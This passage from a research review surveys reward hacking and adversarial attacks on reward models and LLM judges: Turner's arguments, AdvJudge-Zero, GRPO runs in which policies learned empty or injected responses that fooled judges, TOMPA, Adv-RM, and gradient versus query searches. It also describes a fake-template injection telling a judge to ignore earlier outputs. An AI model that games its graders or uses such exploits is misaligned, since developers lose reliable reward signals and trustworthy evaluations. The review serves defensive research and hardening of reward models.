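Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a broader version of the sampling argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy, but they assume that it explores everything. Turner observes that an AI would quickly destroy itself if it tried every action at least once, so real systems won't explore like that and the theorems don't apply to them. A person can likewise avoid becoming addicted to a highly rewarding drug by never taking it.

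Turner also argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than becoming a goal that the trained system adopts. If a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its routines for recognising and grabbing rubbish. The robot may later learn that a button controls the reward, but it has no particular reason to press the button, because no past reward has strengthened a habit of seeking reward.

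*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, also by Turner, calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". An AI that cares only about a grader's output has a reason to search for plans the grader overrates, but an AI that has come to care about the task itself does not, because fooling the grader would not get the task done. On this account, the developer needs a grader that reinforces the right behaviour in the situations that arise during training, which is much easier than grading every conceivable plan correctly.

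A policy can exploit a scorer without having reward as a goal. GRPO makes the brace more likely whenever the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, whatever goals the network has, if any. So even if Turner's claim about motives is true, training can still reinforce exploits that the policy samples.

Incomplete exploration favours the intended behaviour only if the reward agrees with the task on the responses the policy writes. Where the two disagree, gradient descent favours whatever gets the reward.

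Turner's conclusions also depend on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment, such as PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. A system that learned to predict the scorer's output and used its predictions to plan would search for high scores deliberately, and it might find exploits that a policy would never sample without planning.

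Pretraining may matter more for language models. The robot starts with no reward-seeking thoughts to reinforce, but a language model has trained on text about exams, graders and cheating before it receives its first reward. Its early samples may therefore include plans for satisfying the grader. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not yet analysed this case.

The exploration argument still holds despite these replies, because a reward model does not have to score strings accurately if no policy will produce them. But the developer has to know which strings those are, and they change as the policy changes.

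### A search through likely text

Li, Wu and Liu designed AdvJudge-Zero, which NeurIPS 2026 accepted, to find exploits that a policy might plausibly write. It uses no gradients and no list of known attacks. It gets its candidates from the judge, which is itself a language model and can therefore generate text as well as grade it:

1. Give the judge model a question, followed by the cue "Solution Process (Final Step Only):", and compute the probabilities of the next token.
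2. Keep the 300 most likely tokens, extend each with likely next tokens, and keep the best 200 two-token strings. Continue up to seven tokens, narrowing the search to 100, 50, 25, 10 and finally 5 strings. This procedure is called beam search.
3. Put each of the roughly 690 strings into the judge's normal prompt as the response to be marked, and keep those that turn a "No" into a "Yes".
4. Repeat for 50 questions and rank the strings by how many questions they work on.

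The whole search takes 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU. Li, Wu and Liu ran it on six general-purpose judges and four sets of questions, mostly in mathematics. They counted a question as vulnerable if the judge accepted any string in the pool as an answer. On this measure, the false-positive rate was over 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and question set. The exceptions were Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 69%, and Qwen2.5-7B on a multi-subject set, at 79%. Ten hand-picked strings from Zhao and colleagues had average false-positive rates of 54% to 72% on three of the question sets and did as well as the search on GSM8K.

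These rates are high partly because the pools are large. Against Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the best single string worked on 32.7% of the questions, while at least one of the pool's 936 strings worked on 99.85%. But some strings often work on their own. When "Okay," (including the comma) replaced a wrong answer, the judge Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted it 50% to 87% of the time, depending on the question set.

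A policy's attempt at a problem is usually longer than "Okay,", so Li, Wu and Liu also added the strings to the end of plausible wrong answers. The false-positive rate fell to 58% for Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge built on Llama, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 23% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. For five other judges it was between 0% and 8%.

To compare how natural the strings were, Li, Wu and Liu measured their perplexity with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and took the lowest-perplexity string of each kind for each question. The beam search strings had perplexities between 1 and 100, and the GCG strings between a million and 100 million. However, a low perplexity per token does not guarantee that a policy will write the whole string. A seven-token string has a probability of one in 128 at a perplexity of 2, but one in 10^14 at a perplexity of 100, which is too low for any training run to sample it by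 chance.

### Training against the same judge

Li, Wu and Liu then trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. Each GRPO run lasted 500 steps, with 16 responses per step, and the policy never saw the strings from the search. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses. By this measure, 5 of 10 runs collapsed on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K.

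They repeated the experiment with a hardened judge, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples that included the strings from the search with the label "NO". None of the 20 runs collapsed. The median number of wrong responses accepted fell from 168 to 40 on MATH and from 86 to 17 on GSM8K. The means fell much further, but a few runs with very high counts dominate them, including one on GSM8K with 5,629 wrong responses accepted. The policy's responses still shrank to almost nothing in two of the hardened MATH runs, but the judge no longer rewarded them much.

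In the 20 runs with the original judge, 88% of the 13,190 false positives were empty responses. The beam search could not have found this exploit, because its shortest candidate was one token long. On MATH, the policy that went from "AuthProvider" gibberish to empty responses had written coherent solutions until step 149 and then rapidly shortened its answers. This pattern is consistent with rewards for short answers making even shorter ones more likely, but Li, Wu and Liu did not test that explanation.

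Some of the policy's exploits did resemble the search results. On GSM8K, it produced more than 200 responses like "You are a helpful assistant". Hardening also reduced the number of accepted empty responses from 11,594 to 74, even though the search had not found that exploit. This supports the idea that different flaws can share a cause, which the case for gradient attacks also depends on.

### Can the judge stand in for the policy?

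The search assumes that text with high probability under the judge is also text that a policy might write. The evidence for this is indirect, because a judge with 30 billion parameters generated the strings, a model with 7 billion measured their perplexity, and the policy in the main experiment had half a billion. The cue in the search prompt also comes from a judge's template, so a policy answering the question may begin quite differently.

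Li, Wu and Liu also tested the assumption more directly. The table shows how well the strings predicted collapse for four judges. The hardened judge's rate is an average over all four question sets, using strings from other model families, and the other rates are for MATH.

| Judge | Questions on which at least one string worked | Training runs that collapsed on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 5 of 10 |
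| Qwen3-30B-A3B, hardened | 0.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | None |
| general-verifier | 0.0% | 5 of 5 |

The strings were a false alarm for Omni-Judge. They came from searches on other models, and many contained the special markers that separate chat turns. The half-billion-parameter policy did not produce such markers, and Omni-Judge rejected the policy's empty and incorrect responses. Searching with Omni-Judge's own distribution gave 526 strings, but 491 contained a correct answer to one of the test questions, and each of the other 35 worked on only one question. So neither Omni-Judge's distribution nor those of the other models matched what this policy wrote.

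The search made the opposite error with general-verifier, a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, by missing a weakness that appeared in training. The strings almost never fooled the judge, yet it accepted wrong responses in about half of the 8,000 cases in each training run. When the policy's solution was cut off before reaching an answer, the judge made up an answer in its reasoning and then approved it. Unfinished solutions are common in the output of small models, so scoring a few hundred responses from the policy itself would probably have revealed the problem before training began.

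## The case that scores alone suffice when the search starts in the right place

Researchers who build query attacks usually assume that scores alone can guide a search to very bad responses if the search tries the right candidates. The sampling argument assumes the candidates are the policy's own outputs, but an attacker can choose where to start and what to change. If these researchers are right, keeping a scorer's weights secret gives little protection. A training run that finds no exploit is also weak evidence that the next run will find none, since the next run may start from a different model or use different prompts.

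### Candidates matter more than algorithms

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) breaks a text attack into a goal, a set of allowed changes, a search method and constraints on the result. Papers that introduced a new search method often loosened the allowed changes at the same time, so it was unclear which of the two had raised the success rate.

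Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, separated them. They attacked BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The attacker replaced words and saw only the probabilities BERT assigned to each label. The replacements were words with nearby vectors, or came from the dictionary database WordNet or from HowNet, a database of word meanings. The table shows how often each search changed BERT's label.

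| Search method | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words replaced in random order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% |
| Greedy search | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% |
| Beam search, 8 candidates kept | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% |

Replacing greedy search with a particle swarm, the most elaborate method, added 3 to 12 points but took 17 to 25 times as many queries. Switching greedy search from word vectors to HowNet added 54 points. Yoo and colleagues also used gradients to choose which words to replace first. With word vectors, this worked no better than deleting each word in turn and watching the score, and with HowNet it worked worse.

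Looser sets of allowed changes also include replacements that alter a review's meaning. Roth and colleagues say unrestricted replacement is the most effective kind, but that attackers usually avoid it because it ruins grammar and meaning. This isn't a problem when testing a reward model, because the attacker wants a bad response anyway.

### How the searches work

The simplest query attack is random substitution:

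1. Pick a random position in the text and put a random token there.
2. Submit the new text to the scorer.
3. Keep the change if the score rose, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

On the toy scorer with "ant", "bee", "cat" and "dog", this always ends at "dog dog", the best of the 16 suffixes, because every other suffix has at least one single-token swap that improves it. An attacker who scores all six swaps at each step reaches it in two steps and 12 queries. A real 20-token suffix has about 640,000 single-token swaps. GCG uses the gradient to cut these to a shortlist of 5,120, and a query attack needs some other way to avoid wasting queries.

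A good starting text can help. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to win AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, by submitting the same text in reply to every instruction. An optimised suffix on its own was ineffective, and persuasive appeals to the judge, written with ChatGPT, won less than 1% of comparisons. They then wrote a response that imitated the judge's own template. It contained a command to ignore the outputs above, followed by a fake comparison in which the instruction was to output nothing and both outputs were empty. This response had a length-adjusted win rate of 76.8%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified genuine model at the time.

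Random substitution became useful only after that. Zheng and colleagues added a prefix and changed its tokens over 384 steps, using the judge's probabilities on 10 instructions from another dataset to choose between versions. The win rate rose to 86.5%, though most of that total came from work done before the search by a person who understood the template.

Random substitution keeps only one candidate text, so it can get stuck when no single swap improves the score. Beam search, which *AdvJudge-Zero* used to build its strings, keeps several candidates at once. Greedy search is beam search with one candidate.

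Evolutionary searches also keep a population of texts, but they combine words from different texts. In the genetic algorithm that Yoo and colleagues tested, each of 60 texts gets the best available replacement for one randomly chosen word. The algorithm then makes new texts by mixing words from two parents, choosing high-scoring parents more often. A particle swarm mixes each text with its own best version so far and with the best text in the population. Mixing can combine changes made separately in different texts, but in these tests the genetic algorithm often did worse than greedy search.

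Language models can propose larger changes, such as rewriting a whole response. The attacker shows a model the earlier attempts and their scores, and asks for a better one. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose and then refine general descriptions of what a reward model wrongly favours. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often gives higher scores to responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. They also report evidence that evolving proposals over several rounds works better than generating many at once and picking the best. *BiasScope* (2026) applies a similar idea to LLM judges. A teacher model inserts known biases into a dataset to bring out further ones, and a second stage checks on separate data whether these sway the judge.

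*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang) uses a reward model's own scores to steer a language model, as it writes, towards responses that the reward model misjudges. This method needs no list of suspected biases.

Li and colleagues compared seven optimisation attacks on LLM judges under fixed budgets. The attacks that rewrote responses using only the judge's feedback did best. The white-box methods and the one that searched a vocabulary for a universal phrase lowered average scores for all four judges, after a correction for changes in text quality. The white-box attacks ran on other models and their results were then tried on the judge, so their failure does not show that gradients are useless. But an attack that used no feedback beat all seven. It combined several handwritten tricks, such as fake instructions and fake reasoning, and raised the quality-adjusted score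 in 94.6% of cases, although it won only 51.1% of pairwise comparisons.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who wants a gradient can estimate one. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this for image classifiers. They add a small random pattern u to the image x, subtract the same pattern from the original, and compare the two scores. If the score F is 0.31 after adding a tenth of the pattern and 0.29 after subtracting it, F has a slope of about 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 in that direction. Repeating this for n random patterns of size σ gives

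∇F(x) ≈ (1/(2nσ)) Σ uᵢ [ F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ]

The attacker then changes the image a little in the estimated direction and starts again.

This formula comes from the same identity as the policy gradient. For any distribution π that depends on adjustable numbers, the gradient of the average score with respect to those numbers is E[F ∇log π]. Ilyas and colleagues take π to be random noise around the current image, while in reinforcement learning π is the policy and the adjustable numbers are its weights. GRPO therefore also estimates a gradient from scores, although that gradient shows how to change the policy rather than a particular text.

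Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot change a word by a small random amount. But the attacker can make small changes to the weights of a model that writes the text. Training this model as an attacking policy with reinforcement learning therefore avoids the problem of discrete tokens without access to the scorer's weights.

Ilyas and colleagues tried to make Inception-v3, an image classifier, assign a randomly chosen wrong label to slightly altered photographs. Using the classifier's probabilities as feedback, they succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. That median is far less than one query for each of the image's 268,203 pixel values, although in theory the number of queries needed to replace a gradient grows with the number of dimensions.

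### When the scorer returns only a verdict

When the classifier returned only its top label, the same attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries, about 230 times as many, and its success rate fell to 90%. Most small changes leave the label unchanged, so most queries return nothing useful.

Ilyas and colleagues made two changes to cope with this. First, they started the search from a photograph that already had the wanted label and gradually blended in the original while keeping that label. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) describes an earlier attack that took a random walk in the same direction. Second, to replace the missing score, they added random noise to the image many times and counted how often it kept the wanted label. An image that keeps the label under most noise is further inside the category than one that loses it easily.

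Both ideas carry over to LLM judges in principle. An attacker could start from a correct solution that the judge accepts and remove the correct parts one by one while the verdict stays "Yes". The attacker could also test one string on many questions and use the share of acceptances as a score, which is how *AdvJudge-Zero* ranks its strings.

If the judge picks its verdicts at random according to its probabilities, an attacker can also repeat the same query to estimate them. In the earlier example, one token swap raised the probability of "Yes" from 1.8% to 2.9%. Having an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at a 5% significance level would take about 2,800 queries for each version of the text. A white-box attacker can see the improvement after one run of the model. If the judge always gives its most likely verdict, repeating the query gives no new information.

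GRPO also depends more on its starting point when the feedback is a yes-or-no verdict rather than a score. Suppose all eight responses in a group are terrible. A reward model might score them from −22 to −15, and GRPO would reinforce the ones near −15. A judge would answer "No" eight times, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. The policy would have to write an exploit by chance before GRPO could reinforce it, whereas scores can lead it there gradually from a distant starting point.

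### Gibberish found with GRPO

TOMPA (token mapping perturbation attack) produced the gibberish that outscored GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues, who titled an earlier version of their paper *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, trained a policy with ordinary GRPO, except that a fixed table replaced every token before the reward model scored the text. GRPO still updated the policy on its original tokens.

In one version, the table is a random permutation of the vocabulary. The other version needs no table, because language models handle tokens as numbers and the same number stands for different fragments of text in Qwen and Llama vocabularies. Zhang and colleagues passed the policy's numbers straight to a reward model with the other vocabulary. A training pipeline could do the same by accident if it skipped the usual step of turning tokens back into text.

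They tested both versions on 100 prompts against two Skywork V2 reward models. "Wins" is the share of responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text scored | Llama-based model: mean | Wins | Qwen-based model: mean | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
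| TOMPA, random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Both reward models usually give random tokens low scores. This rules out the possibility that any gibberish would score highly because reward models train on readable answers. The winning strings are rare exceptions, and the search found them using only the scores.

Before training, the policy's permuted responses averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, well below random tokens, and only 9 of 800 beat GPT-5. But GRPO needs only differences between scores, and repeatedly reinforcing the better responses in each group was enough for the attack to succeed. Training took 800,000 queries, from ten passes through 10,000 prompts with eight responses each. GCG's standard recipe uses fewer, 256,000 exact evaluations for a single suffix, but TOMPA produces a policy that can attack any number of new prompts.

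The length of the responses mattered. Zhang and colleagues truncated the gibberish from the mismatched-vocabulary version at various points and scored the results. The Llama-based model scored the first 1,792 tokens at only about +7, well below GPT-5's average, but the full 2,048 tokens at more than +30. An attack limited to a 20-token suffix could not have produced this pattern, whether or not it used gradients. This is perhaps the clearest example of how the set of candidates determines what a search can find.

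A strong enough KL penalty would limit a search like this. With the permutation, the average score rose by about 62 points, or 0.03 points per token for a response of 2,048 tokens. If the training objective is the score minus β times the KL divergence, with β at 0.01, the penalty cancels this gain once the policy has moved about 3 nats per token. With β at 0.001, the penalty is a very weak restraint, because the policy would have to move about 30 nats per token to cancel the gain.

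It is unclear whether TOMPA would stay within such a limit. Its high-scoring gibberish is very repetitive. A permutation turns repetitive text into other repetitive text, so the policy's own output must have been repetitive too, and language models assign high probability to repetition once it has started. The divergence per token may therefore be smaller than one would expect from such strange text. If so, a moderate penalty would not stop the search.

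### Rewarding disagreement between reward models

TOMPA changes what reaches the reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, by Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, leaves the policy's text alone and changes what the policy gets rewarded for. The method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂, with scores rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacking policy receives

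R₁(y) − λR₂(y), if R₁(y) is above a threshold

and otherwise R₁(y) minus a constant large enough to make this outcome always worse. The threshold is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. The weight λ is around 10.

Suppose one response scores 2 with both models and another scores 0.5 with the target and −3 with the second model. Ordinary training against the target would reward the first more. Adv-RM gives the first a reward of 2 − 20 = −18 and the second 0.5 + 30 = 30.5. The attacker needs only a slightly above-average score from the target, so it mostly searches for text that the second model scores very low. When two reward models disagree this strongly, at least one is wrong, and Adv-RM assumes that the target is.

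Bukharin and colleagues first tested this in a synthetic setting, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on its preferences, with the data in a different order for each, and attacked one of them. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacking response above an ordinary one and the large model scored it below. A stricter test required the target to score the response above average and the large model to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average.

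| Attack, on 128 training prompts | Success | Success, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 99.3% | 92.9% |
| TextFooler (replaces words with synonyms) | 9.6% | 0% |
| Over-optimisation (ordinary training, continued too long) | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| StyleAdv (rewrites the text in another style) | 0% | 0% |

None of these attacks used gradients from the target, so access to the weights cannot explain the gap. TextFooler also uses scores, but swapping a few synonyms into a response usually leaves it about as good as before, so the result is unlikely to be an exploit. Over-optimisation is the closest comparison, because it also trains a policy with reinforcement learning. It ran for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, but the policy still mostly wrote good responses with small quirks such as too much formatting.

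Removing parts of Adv-RM confirms that its success came from its objective. With equal weights on the two reward models, success on the strict test fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. Without the threshold, it fell to zero, presumably because the attacker wrote text that both models scored low.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of the benchmark RewardBench. The attacker started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is far smaller than any of its targets. Four people compared the attacking responses with ordinary ones, without knowing which attack had produced each attacking response.

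| Target | Adv-RM | Over-optimisation | TextFooler | What Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% | No punctuation |

The people rated only about 50 responses per method, so these figures are uncertain by several points. LLM judges usually agreed on the order of the methods but not always on the size of the gap. For the 70-billion-parameter target, Adv-RM succeeded 71% of the time according to DeepSeek-R1 and only 24% according to Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks also fool the judges.

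### What ordinary training leaves out

TOMPA and Adv-RM both show that reinforcement learning can find severe exploits from scores alone. They don't show that ordinary training will find them too, even though it uses the same kind of algorithm and the same feedback, because in both cases the researchers redesigned the search first. Zhang and colleagues put a scrambling table between the policy and the reward model, and Bukharin and colleagues rewarded the policy for disagreement. An ordinary run sends the policy's text to the reward model as written and rewards only the score. In the synthetic experiment, ordinary training produced successful attacks on 8% of prompts, even when run for too long.

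There is strong evidence that a lack of gradients won't protect a scorer from a deliberate attacker, but much weaker evidence that training will find the same exploits by itself. Changes to the starting model, the prompts or the reward formula are worth watching because they could give an ordinary training run access to exploits that earlier runs never came near, even if the scorer and the algorithm stay the same.

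The exploits that Adv-RM finds also seem related to ordinary reward hacking. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of them to the target's training data as rejected responses, each paired with a better-than-average ordinary response, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Ordinary policies trained against the resulting reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional one. Their best performance rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that collapse came later. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

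Some of this benefit may come from showing the reward model more kinds of bad text, whatever their source. A method that adds responses to unrelated prompts takes less compute and also did well, though training was still less stable than with Adv-RM. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the results worse, probably because the examples are too similar.

Adv-RM also misses errors that ordinary training can find, because it searches for responses on which two reward models disagree. If both models overrate the same bad response, each giving it a score of 3, the attacker receives 3 − 30 = −27 and learns to avoid it, while a policy in ordinary training receives the full 3 and learns to repeat it. Reward models trained on similar data probably share many such errors.

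## How much does the gradient add when the input is text?

Query attacks and reinforcement learning can find severe exploits without a gradient. A gradient reduces the number of trials needed much less on text than on smooth functions, where a gradient attack could find in an afternoon what a training run would almost never reach. In a direct comparison on reward models, a search guided by gradients was slower than one guided by an ordinary language model.

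### What a gradient is worth on a smooth function

Suppose an attacker could adjust the 150,000 numbers in the vectors of a 100-token string without having to end up with real tokens. Comparing two scores would give the slope of the score in one direction, while the gradient would give the slope for each of the 150,000 numbers.

Computing the gradient also takes little compute. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, notes that the whole gradient takes at most four times as much work as computing the function once, however many dimensions the input has.

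To put numbers on this, suppose the score falls short of its maximum by half the squared distance to the best point. The gradient then points straight at the best point, and one step of the right length reaches it, for the price of about four scores. An attacker who sees only scores has two options:

- Nudge each number in turn and record the change. This takes 150,001 scores and reconstructs the gradient, at about 37,500 times the cost.
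- Pick a random direction, measure its slope with two scores and take the best step along it. In 150,000 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the right one, so each step closes on average only 1/150,000 of the remaining gap. Closing 99% of it takes about 690,000 steps, or 1.4 million scores.

Nesterov proves that random search of this kind needs at most about n times as many steps as gradient descent on smooth convex functions, where n is the number of dimensions. (A convex function has a single valley, so a search for the lowest point cannot get stuck in the wrong one.) In a numerical test, gradient descent reached the target accuracy in 7,654 steps and random search took about 31,058 times n, or roughly 4n times as many. Nesterov attributes the extra factor of four to a cautious choice of step size.

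A cleverer method that uses only scores would not help much. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) study noisy convex functions where the search can compare two scores under the same noise. Getting within ε of the best value takes on the order of 1/ε² steps with gradients and d/ε² with pairs of scores, where d is the number of dimensions. They prove that no method using only pairs of scores can beat the second rate by more than a constant factor. With ε at 0.1, d at 150,000 and the constants set to 1, the search takes 100 steps with gradients and 15 million with pairs of scores. If each score has independent noise, the number of steps can grow with d². An attacker probably faces this worse case with an LLM judge that samples its verdicts, because the attacker can't make the judge repeat a random draw on a different text.

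The whole advantage depends on gradients taking little compute. Duchi and colleagues observe that if each entry of the gradient took as much compute as a score, the two approaches would need the same amount overall.

These are worst-case results, and the functions in the lower-bound proof depend equally on every dimension. A real scorer may depend mainly on a few directions, which may be why Ilyas and colleagues could fool an image classifier with far fewer queries than the image had pixel values.

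### Token swaps are large steps

Gradient descent works because it can take small steps. For a function whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L, a standard inequality limits the error of the first-order estimate:

| r(y) − r(x) − ∇r(x)·(y − x) | ≤ (L/2) · ‖y − x‖²

The gain estimated from the gradient grows in proportion to the distance moved, but the possible error in the estimate grows with the square of the distance. A search over images can take steps small enough to make the error negligible, but a search over text has to move all the way to another token's vector, so the error can be large.

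This is why the estimate put "dog ant" first in the toy example. Starting from "ant ant", L is 2 in the first position, so the limit on the error is the square of the distance:

| New first token | Distance | Estimated score | True score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bee | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | 3 | 8 | −1 | 9 |

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO-Attack* that GCG's ranking, which relies on this estimate, mixes how well a swap agrees with the gradient's direction with how far it moves. Suppose the gradient has length 1. A token at distance 1 that is closely aligned with the gradient (a cosine of 0.9) has an estimated gain of 0.9. A token at distance 3 that is poorly aligned (a cosine of 0.4) has an estimated gain of 1.2, so it ranks higher. But if L is 1, the inequality guarantees a gain of at least 0.4 from the nearer token, while the farther one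 could lower the score by as much as 3.3.

Xu and colleagues corrected the ranking by filtering tokens by direction before considering distance. In tests on a chat model, this raised the attack's success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of iterations from 702 to 620. So the ranking error is real, but correcting it helps only modestly, likely in part because GCG already re-scores its candidates exactly and throws out the bad ones.

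*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* provides good evidence of how much re-scoring contributes. It uses a linear formula to approximate gradients from the model's internal state. The table compares these predicted gradients with exact ones in two kinds of attack on chat models. One takes ten small steps directly on the token vectors without re-scoring candidates, and the other is GCG.

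| Model attacked | Ten steps on vectors, exact | Ten steps on vectors, predicted | GCG, exact | GCG, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.6% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 18.7% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.3% | 15.4% | 17.2% | 19.4% |

The cruder gradient ruined the attack on continuous inputs but made no clear difference with tokens. This doesn't show that GCG needs no gradient, because the predictions still carry information about the true gradient, and an attacker needs the model's weights to fit the formula. The experiment also didn't test a version of GCG that draws its candidates at random and then re-scores them. Its only random baseline was a single random suffix with no search, which succeeded 5.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% on Llama-2-7B.

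Each GCG step in the original recipe re-scores 512 candidates, so the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the compute if it takes about as much as four scores. It gives a rough estimate of how every possible swap would affect the score, which is very useful if good swaps are rare. If one swap in 100 improves the score, 512 candidates drawn at random will include an improvement 99% of the time, so the gradient is helpful but not essential. The chance falls to 40% if one swap in 1,000 is an improvement, and to 5% if one in 10,000 is. The gradient therefore matters most late in a search, when most swaps lower the score, or when only a few tokens can be changed.

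### Three sources of candidates under one budget

Tamber and colleagues ran something close to the missing experiment. They used the same search each time and changed only where the candidates came from:

- **Crude edits** insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words, without any guidance.
- **Gradient-guided swaps** use the first-order estimate to propose tokens. The method is HotFlip, an older relative of GCG.
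- **Masked-model swaps** hide a word and let ModernBERT-large, a language model trained to fill in blanks, propose replacements that fit the context.

At each step, every attack made 16 variants of each of its 16 current versions of the text, scored all 256 exactly and kept the best 16. Each attack could run for up to 512 steps, which allows about 131,000 scores per attacked text. Only the gradient-guided attack needs the scorer's weights.

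For reward models, they took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good response and three rejected ones. They kept only prompts on which no reward model in their main comparison made a mistake before the attack. The attack tried to raise the rejected responses above the good one. They also attacked two kinds of search model: a retriever, which finds passages relevant to a query, and a reranker, which sorts the passages found. For these models, the attack had to move an irrelevant passage to first place. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps.

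| Scorer | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, 0.1 billion parameters | 99.7% (63) | 100% (16) | 100% (34) |
| Reranker, 0.6 billion | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) |
| Their own reward model, 3 billion | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1 billion | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3 billion | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) |
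| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) |

On the retriever, attacks using the gradient needed a quarter as many steps as crude edits. This is the kind of advantage the theory predicts, though far smaller. On the four reward models, using the gradient was hardly faster than crude edits, and on the smallest Skywork model it was slower. Masked-model swaps were the fastest attack on every reward model.

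The retriever may be easier to attack with gradients because each token in a passage may have a fairly separate effect on the score. The retriever averages the final vectors of all the tokens and compares the result with the query, whereas a reward model's score comes from the end of a long computation in which the tokens interact. Tamber and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their scorers also differ in size and training.

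Some successes of the masked-model swaps are probably not exploits. The test checks whether the edited response now outscores the good one, but not whether the edited response is still bad. In one published example, 195 swaps turned the end of a set of harmful instructions into a garbled warning against using them. A reward model that raises its score for such a change isn't entirely wrong. Gradient-guided and crude edits mostly produce nonsense, so their successes are more clearly errors by the reward model. This weakens the case for masked-model swaps as the best attack, but the gradient still has only a small lead over unguided typing errors.

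The budget mattered more than the gradient. When Tamber and colleagues cut the budget for crude edits to a sixteenth, the success rate fell from 99.7% to 72.2% against the retriever and from 78.0% to 9.3% against a hardened version of it. A developer who tested with the smaller budget would have thought the hardened version nearly safe.

GCG fooled Gao's classifier far more often than ordinary English did, but these results suggest that the gap may owe more to the choice of tokens than to the gradient. GCG could use any token, while the rewording was limited to ordinary English, and Gao did not run a score-only search over arbitrary tokens. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues similarly found current gradient attacks unreliable against language models in general, and recommended searches that work on text directly.

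### Does hardening against one attack help against the others?

Gradient attacks would still be worth running if repairing the flaws they find also repaired others. Tamber and colleagues tested this by making a one-step edit to each response in the reward models' training data and adding a penalty whenever the edited version scored higher than the original. They also tried shifting the token vectors slightly along the gradient, without turning the result back into text. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against the 3-billion-parameter reward model at a medium strength of training. The last column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a good response raised its score.

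| Trained against | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Shifts in token vectors | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

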